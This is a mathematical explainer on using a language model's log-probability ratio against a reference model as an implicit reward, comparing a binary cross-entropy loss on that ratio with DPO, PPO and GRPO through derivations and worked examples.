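# Cross-entropy training of log-probability ratios as rewards, compared with DPO, PPO and GRPO

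## What does it mean to use a log-probability ratio as a reward?

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Developers first train it on very large collections of documents, then usually train it further to make its responses more helpful or more often correct. This second stage needs a score for each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure, people compare responses. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

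Some simpler methods have no separate scorer. They compute the reward from the language model being trained, called the policy π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and a frozen reference model π_ref, which is usually an earlier copy. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this reward with pairs of responses, and a binary cross-entropy loss uses it with single responses that have labels such as "correct" or "incorrect".

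### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up a response y gives the probability of the whole response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

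log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

A response's log-probability under the policy is a poor measure of quality on its own. It is a sum of token log-probabilities, none of which can be positive, so long responses tend to score below short ones. An unusual surname also lowers the score, however good the response is. Subtracting the response's log-probability under the reference model removes much of this effect, since a rare surname is improbable under both models. The difference is the log-ratio, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is positive if the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less. The implicit reward is the log-ratio multiplied by a positive constant β.

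Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, and its natural logarithm is −2.41. If the reference model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.045 and its logarithm is −3.10. The log-ratio is therefore 0.69, all of which comes from the second token.

The reward is the log-ratio multiplied by a constant, β. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.05 for models that grade solutions to mathematics problems. At that value, a reward of 1 requires a log-ratio of 20, so the policy must assign the response about 485 million times the probability that the reference model does. Over a solution of 200 tokens, this is an average increase of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

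The usual alternative is an explicit reward model. To build one, researchers take a language model and replace its final layer, which converts the internal state into token probabilities, with a layer that outputs a single number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a randomly initialized linear function of the model's final embedding, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same kind of replacement. The reward is ⟨u, h⟩, the inner product of a trained vector u with the hidden state h that the network computes for the prompt and response.

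*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an explicit reward model and an implicit one, which uses the log-probability ratio as its reward, differ little in design, since both can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss. But raising the implicit reward of a response necessarily makes the policy more likely to produce it, whereas an explicit reward can rise without changing what a language model would write. Scoring with the ratio also requires running two models, which Yuan and colleagues estimate doubles the computation per score.

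### The objective behind the ratio

Nothing so far explains why the ratio deserves the name of reward. The justification comes from the objective that RLHF already used, which asks for a high expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), with y sampled from π_θ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the KL penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The same β sets how strongly the penalty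 keeps the policy close to the reference model.

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own responses, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the fraction, and the average becomes that of log[ π / (π_ref exp(r/β)) ]. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not sum to 1. Calling their sum Z(x) and dividing by it gives one:

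π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

The remaining objective to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. This result is older than DPO, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) connects it to economic models of choice in which a decision-maker is penalised for departing from a default behaviour.

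As an example of the reweighting, suppose there are three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the last is correct, and it gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. With β = 1, Z(x) = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 1.344, and the optimal probabilities are 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. With β = 0.5, the correct response's probability rises to 0.65. In both cases the two wrong responses keep their ratio of five to three because they have the same reward.

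Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the toy case with β = 1, the log-ratio of the correct response is 0.70 and that of each wrong one is −0.30. Adding log Z(x), which is 0.30, restores the rewards of 1 and 0. The log-ratio therefore equals the reward minus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.

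That constant is hard to compute because the partition function, Z(x), sums over every response the model could write. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as Zeng and colleagues note, so there are roughly 10^51 possible responses of just ten tokens, and an exact sum would need the reward of each. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it can be estimated by sampling, but when β is small, a few rare responses with high rewards can dominate the average. Rafailov and colleagues say that even the estimate takes a lot of computation. The problem is easier when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model answers correctly with probability p, Z(x) equals 1 − p + p·exp(1/β), so the only unknown is p, which differs from prompt to prompt.

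Rafailov and colleagues also show that the constant does not affect the optimum, because adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Among all the rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has Z(x) = 1, and it is β log(π*/π_ref). Every policy is therefore the exact optimum for a reward equal to its own scaled log-ratio, which is the precise sense in which a language model "is" a reward model. But the ratio carries information about quality only once a loss has tied it to somebody's judgements. At the start of training, if the policy and the reference model are identical, the implicit reward of every response is zero. The ratio also cannot rise for all responses to a prompt at once, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

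### How DPO removes Z(x)

DPO gets rid of the partition function by never scoring a response alone. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, under which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. The formula can be derived by assuming that each person perceives the true reward plus random noise with a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever response looks better, as Zeng and colleagues show. Explicit reward models are usually trained with this formula, by making the observed preferences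 as probable as possible.

Now substitute the expression for r. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. Replacing the unknown optimum π* by the policy under training, and writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, Rafailov and colleagues obtain the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

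Every term in the DPO loss is a log-probability that the policy or the reference model can compute directly. Training needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples from the policy. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people mark the better one, and the policy trains on this fixed dataset. If the data comes from another model that is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses to keep π_ref close to the model that produced the data.

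The equivalence with RLHF assumes that the policy can be any distribution and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which excludes cyclic preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A finite network trained on a finite set of comparisons can only approximate this ideal. The β log Z(x) term also cancels only when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. If the loss labels each response separately, the term stays in the relation between the ratio and the reward.

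### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used in RLHF when DPO appeared. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for general control problems. The policy first generates a batch of samples. The algorithm then estimates an advantage for each action (for a language model, each token), which is how much better the outcome was than expected, and updates the policy several times on that batch before sampling again. A second network, the value model, learns to predict the expected outcome. The updates maximise the average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ), where A is the advantage, ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the snapshot of the policy that generated the batch, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once ρ has passed the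 limit in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version with ε = 0.2 reached an average normalised score of 0.82, while the version with no clipping or penalty scored −0.39, worse than a random policy.

PPO's ρ compares the policy with a snapshot that changes with every batch, and it only limits the size of an update. The ratio that DPO uses as a reward compares the policy with a fixed reference model. PPO for language models also uses this second ratio, but as a penalty. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard practice as maximising r − β log(π_θ/π_ref). The two uses agree at the optimum, where this penalised reward equals β log Z(x) for every response. In the toy case above, it is 0.30 for the correct answer and both wrong ones, so no response has an advantage.

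Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective and drops the value model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which notes that a value model is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when a reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO samples a group of G responses to one prompt, scores each, and gives every token of response i the advantage

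A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If two of eight responses are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, scored them with a learned reward model, and put the KL penalty directly in the loss with a coefficient of 0.04. Later work often replaces the reward model with a rule. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if a checker finds the response equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL penalty as well, so the reference model has no part in training and the formula for π* no longer describes the training target.

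### Sources and grouping of the responses

PPO and GRPO are online methods, meaning that the policy generates the responses it trains on, so the data change as the policy changes. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses that a person or an earlier model produced beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* classes DPO as offline, which is its original form, but a developer can also apply the DPO loss to fresh pairs sampled from the current policy.

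The methods also differ in how they need responses to be grouped. Paired data contain a better and a worse response to the same prompt. In unpaired data, each response has its own good or bad label, and a prompt may have one response or many that are all wrong. DPO needs paired data, while the cross-entropy loss can also use unpaired data. GRPO uses a separate score for each response but needs several responses per prompt to compute an average score. The table describes each method in its usual form.

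| Method | Score of a response | Loss or objective | Grouping of the data | Who generated the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the ratio | β × log-ratio | Binary classification against a label of 0 or 1 | Single responses | Usually an earlier model (offline) |
| DPO | β × log-ratio | Logistic loss on the difference between two scores | Pairs for one prompt | Usually the reference model or another earlier model (offline) |
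| PPO | Reward model or rule | Clipped objective, advantages from a value model | Single responses | The policy (online) |
| GRPO | Reward model or rule | Clipped objective, advantages from the group's mean and spread | Several responses per prompt | The policy (online) |

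## How does cross-entropy fit the ratio to good-or-bad labels?

A classifier with two classes usually computes one number for each item, turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, and compares the probability with the true label. The cross-entropy (CE) loss on the log-ratio treats responses in the same way. Take a response y to a prompt x, with a label l that is 1 if the response is good and 0 if it is bad. The number is the implicit reward r, which is β times the log-ratio, and σ(r) is the predicted probability that the response is good. The loss is

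L_CE = −[ l log σ(r) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r)) ]

The cross-entropy loss is −log σ(r) for a good response and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a bad one. If r = 0, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for either label. If r = 2.2, the prediction is 0.9, and the loss is 0.11 if the response is good and 2.30 if it is bad. Training minimises the average loss over all labelled responses.

Yuan and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. Minimising it as printed would make correct solutions less likely and wrong ones more likely, so either the omission is a misprint or they mean the formula to be maximised. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) restate the same loss with the minus sign in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*.

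"Cross-entropy" is also the name of the loss in pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. There, the model makes a prediction at each position, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class and the token that follows as the correct one. Summed over a response, this loss equals −log π_θ(y|x), so minimising it always makes the response more likely, and it cannot use a "bad" label. The binary loss is computed from one prediction per response, and minimising it lowers the probability of bad responses. Yuan and colleagues also describe reward models that read a response and predict "good" or "bad" as the next token. The score from these models, like an explicit reward, is separate from the probability of writing the response.

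### The gradient

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of log σ(r) is 1 − σ(r), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(r)) is −σ(r). The derivative of the loss with respect to r is therefore −[ l(1 − σ(r)) − (1 − l)σ(r) ], which simplifies to −(l − σ(r)). Since the reference model is frozen, r depends on θ only through log π_θ, and its gradient is β ∇log π_θ(y|x). Multiplying the two gives

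∇L_CE = −β (l − σ(r)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

In *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor, label minus prediction, for any score that depends on the policy. Their full gradient has another term because the policy generates the responses as it trains. That term is absent when the set of responses is fixed.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a response follows the gradient ∇log π_θ(y|x). An update on a good response is therefore a fine-tuning step with weight β(1 − σ(r)), and an update on a bad response is a fine-tuning step in reverse with weight βσ(r). Both weights start at β/2, because r starts at zero, and they never exceed β. The weight shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. At r = 2.2, the weight is 0.1β for a good response and 0.9β for a bad one.

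This fading matters most for bad responses, because their log-probability can fall without limit, whereas that of a good response cannot rise above zero. A constant downward push would keep changing the model long after a bad response's probability had become negligible. Some evidence comes from DPO, whose gradient has a similar weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without it.

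The fading slows the policy's movement but does not stop it. If each response has one fixed label, the loss keeps falling as r rises on a good response or drops on a bad one, so no finite reward minimizes it. The RL objective, by contrast, has a definite optimum, π*, for a given β. With the CE loss, how far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training.

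### What β does to the scale

For a prediction of 0.9, r must equal log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. At β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues chose by experiment, this requires a log-ratio of 44 nats (units of natural logarithm). Over a 300-token response, that averages about 0.15 nats per token, or a 16% increase in each token's probability. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

| β | Log-ratio needed for σ(r) = 0.9 | Nats per token, over 300 tokens | Factor on each token's probability | Weight of each response at the start |
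|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 0.73 | 2.08 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.073 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.0073 | 1.007 | 0.5 |

The smaller β is, the further the policy has to move from the reference model before its predictions fit the labels and the updates shrink. When β is large, a slight change in the probabilities is enough, so the policy stays close to its starting point. The CE loss has no KL penalty, so β limits the policy's movement only by scaling the log-ratio.

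If β is too small, some good responses can never get a confident prediction. A policy cannot give a response a probability above 1, so the log-ratio is at most −log π_ref(y|x). It has no lower limit, so bad responses don't have this problem. Suppose the reference model gives the tokens of a 300-token response an average log-probability of −0.3. The response's total log-probability is then −90, so its log-ratio cannot exceed 90. At β = 0.05 the reward can reach 4.5, for a prediction of 0.99. At β = 0.01 it can reach only 0.9, for a prediction of 0.71.

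Length has a similar effect, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. At β = 0.05, a good response of 30 tokens needs about 1.5 nats per token to reach a prediction of 0.9, which would more than quadruple each token's probability. A response of 3,000 tokens needs each token's probability to rise by only 1.5%. The same small change in the policy can therefore produce confident predictions for long responses and predictions near 0.5 for short ones, so Gao and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens. They also add a margin m, so that the loss favours scores above m for good responses and below −m for bad ones. *Rewards as Labels* (2026), which treats rewards of 0 and 1 as class labels during reinforcement learning, also uses length-normalised scores. Values of β are not comparable between summed and length-normalised losses. With an average of 0.15 nats per token, a normalised score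 of 2.2 needs a β of about 15.

### A constraint that an ordinary classifier lacks

An explicit reward model can give a high score to every response to an easy prompt, but the log-ratio cannot rise for all of them at once. Averaging the implicit reward over the responses that the reference model would write gives

E[ r ] = β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = −β KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ), with y sampled from π_ref

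This divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the penalty in the RL objective. The divergence is never negative, so the average implicit reward is at most zero.

*From r to Q* (2024) states this identity and uses it to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. The preferred responses then resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average reward has to fall below its starting value of zero. In an experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, the rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them widened. Without the earlier fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero. DPO's loss can decrease while both rewards fall because it depends only on the gap, whereas the CE loss on a good response decreases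 only if that response's own reward rises.

The conflict is clearest on a prompt that the reference model usually answers well. Suppose 80% of its responses are good. A calibrated classifier, whose predictions match the observed frequencies, would predict 0.8 for every response if it could not tell the good responses from the bad. That prediction requires a reward of log 4, or 1.39, for each response, but the average reward cannot be above zero.

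The problem remains even if the policy separates good responses from bad ones perfectly. If it writes only the good responses, in the same proportions as before, each becomes 1.25 times as likely, so its log-ratio is 0.22. At β = 0.05, its reward is 0.011 and the prediction is 0.503. The loss is zero on the bad responses but 0.688 on the good ones, for an average of 0.55. No other policy gives a lower average, yet a classifier that ignored the responses and always predicted 0.8 would have a lower average loss of 0.50.

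These averages are over every response the reference model could write, but the training set contains only a handful for each prompt (Yuan and colleagues used eight). Suppose all eight are good and each has a log-probability of −90 under the reference model, as in the example above. Raising every log-ratio to 44 brings each log-probability to −46, and the eight together then have less than 10^−19 of the policy's probability. The policy can predict 0.9 for all of them, and the training loss can be low. The probability they gain comes from responses outside the training set, and the loss does not depend on the probabilities of those responses.

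The constraint would be visible on fresh responses from the reference model, because only a small fraction of them can get a high reward. Averaged over the reference model's samples, the ratio π_θ/π_ref is at most 1, since the average is a sum of the policy's probabilities. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction e^−k of the samples can have a ratio of e^k or more. At β = 0.05, a reward of 0.2 requires a log-ratio of 4 and gives a prediction of about 0.55. So at most 1.8% of the fresh responses can get a prediction that high, even if nearly all of them are correct. This limit is calculated from the definitions and applies only to samples from the reference model's own distribution. Responses from a different model, or from the same model at a different sampling temperature, can exceed it.

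The limit applies to the level of the rewards, so a policy could still rank fresh responses correctly by giving good ones a reward just below zero and bad ones a reward far below it. The level matters when somebody reads σ(r) as the probability that a response is correct. It also matters in training, because a good response whose reward stays near zero keeps a gradient weight near β/2, however well the policy separates good responses from bad.

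Responses that the policy itself generates have an average implicit reward of β KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), which is never negative. This is true even on a prompt that the policy always gets wrong.

### Adding an offset

The constraint comes from the term β log Z(x), which cancels in DPO but not in a loss that scores each response alone. The CE loss omits this term, which amounts to assuming that Z(x) = 1 for every prompt. One fix is to subtract an offset δ from the implicit reward r before applying the sigmoid, making the prediction σ(r − δ). Setting δ = −β log Z(x) restores the missing term.

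In the example with 80% good responses, an offset of −1.39 turns a reward of zero into a prediction of 0.8. It also changes the weights at the start of training to 0.2β for each good response and 0.8β for each bad one, so the two groups have equal total weight. For a hard prompt where only 10% of responses are good, the corresponding offset is +2.2.

The right offset therefore differs from prompt to prompt. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the missing term can closely follow a prompt's difficulty. The paper trains a policy with rewards of 0 and 1 and learns an estimate of Z(x) alongside it. The reference is the snapshot of the policy that generated the latest responses. The paper proves that the snapshot's accuracy on a prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the snapshot and the updated policy. When a mathematics model with 1.5 billion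 parameters was trained this way, the divergence term averaged below 0.004 throughout, so β log Z(x) nearly equaled the accuracy. The paper uses a squared-error loss and its rewards are not log-odds, so these numbers do not apply to the CE loss. But in both cases the missing term is larger on prompts with more good responses.

Estimating a separate offset for each prompt requires either several responses per prompt or a model of how hard the prompts are. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses one offset for the whole data set, which requires neither. KTO, another method for good-or-bad labels, subtracts a reference point in a similar way. A single offset can correct for the overall share of good responses, but it is still too high for the easiest prompts and too low for the hardest.

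Li and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt and subtract the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. This cancels any term that depends only on the prompt, as in DPO. But the scores for each prompt then sum to zero, so the predictions cannot all be above 0.5, even if every response is correct.

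## How is this loss related to DPO?

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, while the CE loss depends on the value of each. A developer with paired data can use either loss. For the CE loss, each pair becomes one response labelled good and one labelled bad.

DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, both with weight β(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)), where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the better and worse responses. Both rewards are zero at the start of training, so this weight is β/2. The CE loss also gives each response a weight of β/2 at that point, so on the same pairs the two losses start with the same gradient. Their gradients differ only once the rewards move away from zero.

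### The CE loss as an upper bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues prove that the CE loss, summed over the two responses in a pair, is always larger than the DPO loss on that pair. The proof takes a few lines. Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), the loss on the better response is log(1 + a), with a = e^(−r_w), and the loss on the worse one is log(1 + b), with b = e^(r_l). Then

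CE = log(1 + a) + log(1 + b) = log(1 + a + b + ab)

DPO = log(1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l))) = log(1 + ab)

Both a and b are positive, so the CE loss is larger than the DPO loss by log(1 + (a + b)/(1 + ab)). If training brings the CE loss on a pair down to 0.1, the DPO loss on that pair must be below 0.1, even though no term in the CE loss compares the two responses. A policy can therefore learn which of two responses is better from labels on single responses.

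The CE loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, so it can be large even when the DPO loss is small. If the better response has a reward of −10 and the worse one has a reward of −20, the DPO loss is 0.00005 because the gap between them is large, but the CE loss is 10 because the better response's own reward is very low.

Jung and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks during training, since a falls when the better response's reward rises and b falls when the worse response's reward drops. But if both rewards move in the same direction, either a or b grows.

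### How an offset tightens the bound

Subtracting the same offset δ from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so the DPO loss and the product ab stay the same. The other two terms become a·e^δ and b·e^(−δ). The CE loss is still an upper bound on the DPO loss for any δ, and the bound is tightest when these two terms are equal, at δ = (r_w + r_l)/2. Jung and colleagues call this correction a reward shift.

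For example, suppose the better response has a reward of 3 and the worse one a reward of 2, so the midpoint is 2.5. The weights in the table are multiples of β.

| Loss | Value on the pair | Upward weight on the better response | Downward weight on the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| CE without offset | 2.18 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| CE with offset 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

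Without the offset, a reward of 2 gives the worse response a predicted probability of 0.88 of being good. Nearly all of the update corrects that prediction, and very little of it raises the reward of the better response. With rewards of −2 and −3, the imbalance reverses: the better response gets a weight of 0.88 and the worse one 0.05, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning on good responses. The offset restores the balance in both cases. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which restates the method, also says the offset keeps the gradients informative across samples.

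The midpoint offset also caps the gap, which has no upper limit without an offset. When both terms equal t, the gap is log[(1 + t)²/(1 + t²)], which is at most log 2, or about 0.69.

Unpaired data have no midpoints, so Jung and colleagues use one offset for the whole data set. They set it halfway between the average implicit reward of the good responses and that of the bad responses, and track it with a moving average during training. This works well if most pairs have similar midpoints. But if half the pairs have rewards of 3 and 2 and the other half have −2 and −3, the offset is zero and the CE loss on every pair is still 2.18.

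### What happens when labels are noisy

An upper bound on the DPO loss guarantees little about where that loss has its minimum. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the CE loss can in principle approach zero, and the DPO loss then approaches zero too. In that case, neither loss has a finite minimiser. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that nearly deterministic preferences can make DPO overfit the data and ignore the KL penalty.

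With inconsistent labels, the two losses can have different minimisers. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and six in seven prefer the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the reward difference is log 6, or 1.79. For the CE loss, the first response is labelled good in six of seven cases and the second in one of seven. With the best offset for this prompt, the CE loss is lowest when the shifted rewards are +1.79 and −1.79. Their difference is 3.58, twice the DPO value, which corresponds to preference odds of 36 to one instead of six to one. At that difference the DPO loss is 0.54, compared with its minimum of 0.41.

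The bound doesn't help here. The lowest possible CE loss on the pair is 0.82, so the bound guarantees only a DPO loss below 0.82, but an untrained policy identical to the reference model already has a DPO loss of 0.69. If people agreed at the same rate on every pair, that rate would have to exceed about 89% before the bound could guarantee any improvement over the untrained policy.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that depends on how far the DPO loss is from its minimum. It defines accuracy as how often training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. If the DPO loss is ε above the lowest value that any predictor could reach, accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible. An excess of 0.02 could therefore lower accuracy by up to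 20 percentage points. A CE loss close to its minimum gives no such guarantee, because the DPO loss can still be some way above its minimum.

In the example, both losses still rank the first response higher. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They split each comparison in the same way, train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won, and use its logit (the log-odds it predicts) as the reward. The classifier ranks a pair correctly whenever it classifies both responses correctly, so its error rate on pairs is at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. The logit reflects a response's chance of beating a random opponent.

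Their argument works for an explicit reward model used to pick the best of several samples, since any increasing transformation of the reward would leave the choice unchanged. It only partly applies to the log-ratio, because the log-ratio's size also determines how often the policy generates each response. If β = 1 and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, a policy trained with DPO generates the first response six times as often as the second, while a policy at the minimum of the CE loss generates it 36 times as often.

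### DPO as conditional logistic regression

An exact relation between the losses exists if each response gets its own label and the labels are independent. Let y₁ be good with probability p₁ and y₂ with probability p₂, and let s₁ and s₂ be the log-odds, so that s₁ = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)). Suppose exactly one of the two responses turns out to be good. The chance that it is y₁ is

P( y₁ is the good one ) = p₁(1 − p₂) / [ p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) ]

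Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) leaves only the odds:

P( y₁ is the good one ) = e^(s₁) / ( e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) ) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-odds as rewards. DPO trained on pairs with exactly one good response therefore fits the difference between the two log-odds, so any constant added to both cancels.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to study matched pairs. A case-control study compares people who have a disease (cases) with similar people who do not (controls), often by matching each case to a control of the same age or from the same family. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* (Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues, 2015) gives each matched set its own intercept α, which represents its baseline odds of disease. A person's log-odds are then α plus a weighted sum of risk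 factors. Conditional logistic regression removes α by conditioning on each set containing exactly one case. For pairs, the result is an ordinary logistic regression, with no intercept, on the difference between the case's and the control's risk factors.

DPO is a conditional logistic regression in which each prompt is a matched set, the good response is the case and the bad response is the control. If the log-odds s(x, y) are used as the reward in the RL objective, each prompt has an intercept of β log Z(x), which DPO removes by conditioning. The CE loss is an ordinary logistic regression on single responses, and without an offset it fixes every prompt's intercept at zero.

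The conditional approach also works for sets of one case and several controls. The case's chance of being the affected member of its set is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s over the set, so the intercept cancels again. The corresponding loss for a language model would compare one correct solution with several wrong ones to the same problem.

Conditioning on exactly one response being good discards some of the data. If two responses are good with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, both are good 54% of the time and both are bad 4% of the time. DPO can use only the remaining 42% of pairs, whereas the CE loss uses every label.

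Sun and colleagues show that, for explicit reward models, comparing responses to different prompts can produce more reliable labels, because the true rewards tend to be further apart. This method does not carry over directly to DPO, because comparing across prompts leaves the term β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) in the formula.

Assuming that labels are independent is stronger than DPO needs. It implies that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but judgements made by comparing responses may not follow it even when they rank the responses consistently. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities imply that the third should be 0.84. Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by adding the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A for each set of three responses. The sum is zero for every set exactly when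 the Bradley–Terry formula holds. If the formula does not hold, a larger network cannot remove the error.

### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and β = 1. The first is good with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. Their odds of being good are 9 and 1.5, a ratio of 6. DPO therefore makes the first response six times as probable as the second, with probabilities of 0.857 and 0.143.

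Let q be the policy's probability for the first response, so the rewards are log 2q and log 2(1 − q). Without an offset, the average CE loss is lowest when q is about 0.65. The predictions are then 0.56 for the first response and 0.41 for the second, far below the true values of 0.9 and 0.6, because raising one reward lowers the other.

The right offset is −log Z(x). Here Z(x) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.25, so the offset is −1.66. With this offset, the CE loss is lowest when the predictions are 0.9 and 0.6. The policy then gives the first response a probability of 0.857, as DPO does.

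On a hard prompt, the CE loss without an offset moves the policy too far instead of too little. If the two responses are good with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, the odds ratio is again six and DPO again gives the first response 0.857. The CE loss without an offset gives it about 0.93, because the loss mainly pushes the rewards down and the second response's reward has to fall further. The correct offset for this prompt is +0.94.

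When there is only one prompt, the offset that Jung and colleagues use to tighten the bound is close to the missing intercept from the regression argument. Their loss averages over good and bad responses separately, which gives the two groups equal total weight. Good labels are three times as common as bad ones here, so equal weighting subtracts log 3 from both log-odds. The difference between the log-odds is unchanged, but the correct offset becomes −0.56. Training with the reward shift settles at an offset of about −0.52 and a probability of 0.85 for the first response.

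The effect of a missing intercept depends on how strongly the matched sets differ. Kuo, Duan and Grady (2018), in *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?*, simulated a disease whose risk rises with age and with an exposure, and matched each case to a control of similar age. When exposed people were 5 or 10 years older on average than unexposed people, ordinary and conditional regression both estimated the effect of exposure to within 5%. When the difference was 20 years, ordinary regression underestimated the effect by more than 5%, while conditional regression was still within 5%.

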